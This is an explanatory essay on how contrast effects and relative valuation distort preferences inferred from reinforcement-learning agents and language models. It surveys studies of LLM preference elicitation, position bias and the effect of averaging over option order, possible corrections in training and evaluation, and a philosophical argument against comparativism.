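About 20 independently trained agents would usually be enough to detect an 82% preference. With ω = 0.05, the preference is only 56%, and detecting it with 80% probability takes about 500 agents. The researcher should swap the names of the two 20s for half the agents, so that any preference for one name cancels out. The researcher should also choose for the agents during training, so that each agent takes both 20s equally often and a habit of repeating choices cannot produce the preference.

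### Inferring rewards from biased choices

An observer who knew that β was 5 but assumed absolute values would infer from the 82% that the agent valued one 20 six points more than the other. The agent's other choices would support this mistaken inference.

| Option | Agent's value | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20, learned beside 10 | 0.65 | 23 |
| 20, learned beside 30 | 0.35 | 17 |
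| 30 | 1 | 30 |

The inferred rewards are consistent and correctly predict every choice among the four options. More choices of the same kind would only make the observer more confident in those rewards. Coherent choices therefore cannot rule out a contrast effect. To find the error, the observer has to know the real rewards or retrain the agent with different pairs.

Whether a bias makes rewards harder to infer depends on what the observer knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and random error. In small random tasks, an observer watched an agent act and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. When the observer knew the kind and strength of the bias, it inferred rewards better from biased agents than from perfectly rational ones for seven of the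 eight kinds, at one or more strengths.

Biased behaviour can reveal more about an agent's reward function than unbiased behaviour because it can vary more with the reward. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a car that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about which one it had. A car that planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake when its reward for speed was high and merged otherwise, which gave the observer about half of the information needed to identify the reward function.

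In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer that treated a systematically biased agent as rational apart from random errors could infer the agent's reward function less accurately than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the right kind of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do better. The study used simulations because researchers cannot check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one.

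They did not test relative valuation. The closest of their eight biases compresses large gains and losses and can weigh losses more heavily, and it was the only one that never improved inference in the random tasks. The equal-options example suggests that knowing about a relative bias could still help. If the agent prefers an option that was the worse of its pair to the favoured 20, an observer who knows ω can conclude that the option is probably worth more than 28.6, rather than just more than 20. An observer who wrongly guesses that ω is 0.2 infers a gap of 2.5 points between the two 20s, which is still closer to the truth than the 6 points inferred by ignoring the bias. But if ω is 1, choices between options from the two pairs carry no information about absolute reward, so even a perfect model of the bias cannot recover it.

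Modelling random error does not solve this problem. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences together with their choice errors, using a softmax rule with occasional random lapses. Lapses move choice probabilities towards 50%, so they cannot explain a consistent preference between equal options.

### Eliciting preferences from language models

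An observer usually knows neither the rewards nor the contexts in which a language model learned about an outcome. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500 written ones, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each prompt ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

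They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two variances add up to 1, for example, a difference of 1 between the means gives a probability of 84%.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more coherent choices. In the largest, cycles such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x made up less than 1% of the triples tested. They conclude that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". They also report that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others.

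Some models chose the same letter whichever order the two options were listed in. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as a way to express indifference when the prompt does not allow a neutral answer. As further evidence, they report that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices.

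Both findings also fit a position bias that adds a fixed bonus to option A. The model would then choose A in both orders whenever the two outcomes differed by less than the bonus, even if it slightly preferred one. Averaging would remove much of the bonus and so improve the fit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found position bias mostly where the two options were close in utility, which both explanations predict.

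Averaging a model's choice percentages across both orders can hide a real preference. Suppose a model would choose x over y 62% of the time without position bias, a log-odds of 0.5, and being listed first adds 4 to an option's log-odds. The model then chooses x 98.9% of the time when x comes first and 2.9% when it comes second. The average is 50.9%, which looks like indifference. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the 0.5, provided the model sometimes chooses each option in each order.

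*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions, some of which it had written. For 72% of the pairs that included its own text, its choice depended on which description came first. It chose its own text in 83% of the pairs it decided the same way in both orders, but in only 63% of all trials.

### What averaging over order does not control

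Averaging over order does not remove the effect of the context in which an agent learned an outcome. The agent in the equal-options test picks the favoured 20 on 82% of trials whether it comes first or second, so the average is also 82%. Averaging also does not remove contrast between the two outcomes in the prompt, because the agent still compares them in both orders.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave similar answers in seven languages, with different wording and labels, and after long software-engineering logs. The utilities changed little, which is good evidence against some superficial explanations. But the logs were unrelated technical material, so with them the researchers did not test whether a much better or worse outcome earlier in the prompt would shift the next choice.

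Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found larger effects when they changed the available answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint for every pair. Forcing a choice made GPT-4o's preferences look stronger, but it did not create the whole pattern. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a fully indifferent model would have given every country the same average score. GPT-4o may have a weak preference that it reports only when it has to, or it may have learned to give neutral answers to questions about the value of lives.

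*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The researchers then compared each model's ranking of 16 values with its forced choices in moral dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, excluding neutral answers from the abstract questions raised the correlation between ranking and choices from about 0.2 to about 0.7, so the remaining answers seem to reflect firmer preferences. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models chose them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

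The wording of the outcomes can also matter. The online essay *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* mentions that the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist tried several variants of the prompts from *Utility Engineering*. The original prompt asks the model to choose between two statements that certain people have been saved, without saying that the people in the other statement die. When Nostalgebraist made the deaths explicit, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. *Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so the utilities need not match. That is a fair defence of the fitted utilities, but it also means that they do not measure how a model would trade some lives for others.

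A single set of utilities may not describe a model's choices well. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) varied the order, wording and labels of the options, and found that several orderings predicted models' preferences better than one.

Even a coherent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94% accuracy on average. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Judges who did not know which outcome the prompt had offered preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the incentive had no clear effect. When the prompt directly appealed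 for effort, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models could write better. The models also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did respond to some consequences in the prompt.

### Corrections by point of entry

A successful correction should lower the 82% in the equal-options test to 50%. The best correction depends on whether the comparison enters through the agent's encoding, the reward or the evaluator.

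If the agent encodes outcomes relatively, a designer can have it also store each option's average raw reward and how often it has tried that option. The agent must also use these averages when it chooses, since the slot-machine experiments with language models showed that having the numbers is not enough. It could use relative values to learn quickly within a context and the stored averages to choose between contexts.

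Another approach is to train options in overlapping contexts. If each option worth 20 appears beside the 10 on half its trials and beside the 30 on the other half, both have an average relative value of 0.5 and the agent no longer prefers either one. If each 20 appears with the other's usual partner on only a quarter of its trials, the gap in value falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the agent picks the favoured 20 on 68% of trials.

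Pairing every option with every other option also puts unequal options in the right order, because an option's average relative value is then the share of the others that it beats. But eight options make 28 pairs, and 1,000 options make almost 500,000. A chain needs fewer pairs. Pairing 15 with 18, 18 with 21 and 21 with 24 gives average relative values of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and any weight on absolute value then puts the 21 ahead of the 18. This works because the designer has already sorted the options by value. If the chain is out of order, with 21 paired with 24, 24 with 15 and 15 with 18, the 21 gets a relative value of 0 and the 18 gets 1, so the agent could again choose the 18.

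If the reward function subtracts a reference point from each outcome's value, the designer can include that reference point in the state so that the agent can add it back. The designer can also normalize rewards in all contexts with the same fixed mean and scale. GRPO and similar algorithms compare rewards only among responses to the same prompt, so the designer also needs to include some prompts to which the model can give either of the responses it is meant to rank.

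If the comparison comes from the evaluator, an AI judge can score each output in a separate request. A person who rates many outputs cannot forget the previous one, so the designer has to estimate the shift and remove it. Suppose a rater subtracts 20% of the previous item's value from each rating. An item rated 15 after one worth 15 is then worth 15 + 3 = 18, and an item rated 16.2 after one worth 24 is worth 16.2 + 4.8 = 21. A designer who estimates the shift at 10% would remove only half of it. Presenting items in random order makes the estimate more reliable, because an item's value is then unrelated to the value of the one before it.

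A designer who cannot find the source of a distorted preference can train the agent's choices directly. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,200 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Another language model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data. The training moved the probability of each answer towards the share of citizens who chose it and penalized changes to the model's internal activity on ordinary text. Mazeika and colleagues report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. To correct a contrast effect, a designer would set the target for two equal options at 50% each. If the targets came from people who compared outcomes side by side, the model would learn those people's contrast effects too.

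| Correction | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and use raw averages | Extra memory, and perhaps slower choices | Estimating payoffs nearly removed the bias in GPT-4-Turbo; untested with separate relative and absolute values |
| Overlap the contexts | Many more pairs to train | People relied less on relative value after mixed choices; apparently untested in language-model training |
| Put the reference in the state | A larger state; the agent can still gain by delaying rewards | Mathematical argument; apparently untested against contrast |
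| Fix the reward's scale | Large rewards may dominate, and updates may be too large or too small | Follows from the formulas; apparently untested against contrast |
| Score outputs separately | Repeated instructions and noisy scores | Removes earlier outputs from the prompt |
| Estimate the evaluator's shift | Many random orders and a correct model of the shift | Li and Ding's simulations and one comparison with human evaluators |
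| Train the choices directly | A trusted target for each kind of choice | Changed political preferences; apparently untested against contrast |

### When separate and side-by-side judgements disagree

The equal-options test has a correct answer because both options give a reward of 20. Many judgements can't be checked against a known reward, and they can depend on whether the evaluator sees the options together or separately.

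*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models to estimate what flights, apartments and hotels were worth to a user who had described their preferences. If a model values one flight at $400 and another at $350, it should also estimate that a $50 price difference would make the user indifferent between them. The differences between the models' separate valuations persistently disagreed with the price differences they gave for pairs. Khan and colleagues found a similar problem when five models rated cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles. On three of six cultural dimensions, side-by-side and separate ratings gave significantly different average preferences.

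Decision theorists usually take an agent's preferences between pairs of options as basic and derive a ranking from them. Jian (2025) calls this approach comparativism in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*. Its main attraction is that choices reveal comparisons more directly than they reveal how much the agent values each option alone.

Jian argues that contrast effects weaken the case for comparativism. In one of his examples, a buyer wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. A Jaguar doesn't seem expensive enough on its own, but it does beside a very cheap Kia. The buyer likes the Kia on its own because it is spacious and uses little fuel, but he chooses the Jaguar when he compares the two.

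Jian gives two reasons to doubt the buyer's choice of the Jaguar. The choice is based on a distorted judgement of how expensive the car is, and the buyer is likely to be disappointed. Once he has chosen the Jaguar and stopped thinking about the Kia, the contrast that made the Jaguar attractive is gone. If he had judged each car separately, he would have chosen one he still liked afterwards. Jian limits the argument to people who do not foresee this change, since someone who did could take it into account.

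A comparativist could reply that only consistent comparisons should count. Jian answers that preferences distorted by contrast effects can pass every standard test of consistency, since a person may prefer the Jaguar whenever the two cars appear together and have a complete ranking without cycles. The inferred rewards of 10, 17, 23 and 30 in the earlier table also give a complete ranking without cycles.

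Comparativists could also count only comparisons based on accurate judgements. This would exclude contrast effects, but Jian points out that it conflicts with a common view that a rational choice has to make sense given what the person believes at the time. The buyer believes the Jaguar is expensive enough, so advice to buy the Kia would make no sense to him. This objection is weaker for a designer, who wants an agent's values to be accurate and can correct its beliefs.

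Another defence holds that choosing the Jaguar was rational from the buyer's point of view, and that he will still prefer it whenever he compares it with the Kia. On this view, the objection that he is disappointed when he considers the Jaguar alone assumes that separate judgements are the ones that matter. Jian replies that the disappointment can also appear in a comparison, for instance if the buyer would now rather trade the Jaguar away than keep it. Jian adds that someone who can stay satisfied only by thinking of the rejected car is relying on a past alternative, and under many theories of rational choice, past alternatives should not affect how a person evaluates what they have now.

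Jian accepts that a comparison can help people notice real merits they would otherwise miss, and he does not conclude that separate judgements are always better. His argument for separate judgements is strongest when the person will live with one outcome and no longer see the other. Users of language models are usually in this position, because they see one answer without the alternative that a rater saw beside it. Separate ratings are then closer to the user's experience, but they are more affected by changes in how strictly the rater uses the scale.

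An evaluator who prefers one of two answers after comparing them can test whether the preference reflects a real merit or a contrast effect. The evaluator writes down what made the preferred answer better, and other people then judge each answer alone, with that feature pointed out to them. If they also rate the preferred answer higher, the merit is probably real, but if the advantage disappears, a contrast effect is the more likely explanation.
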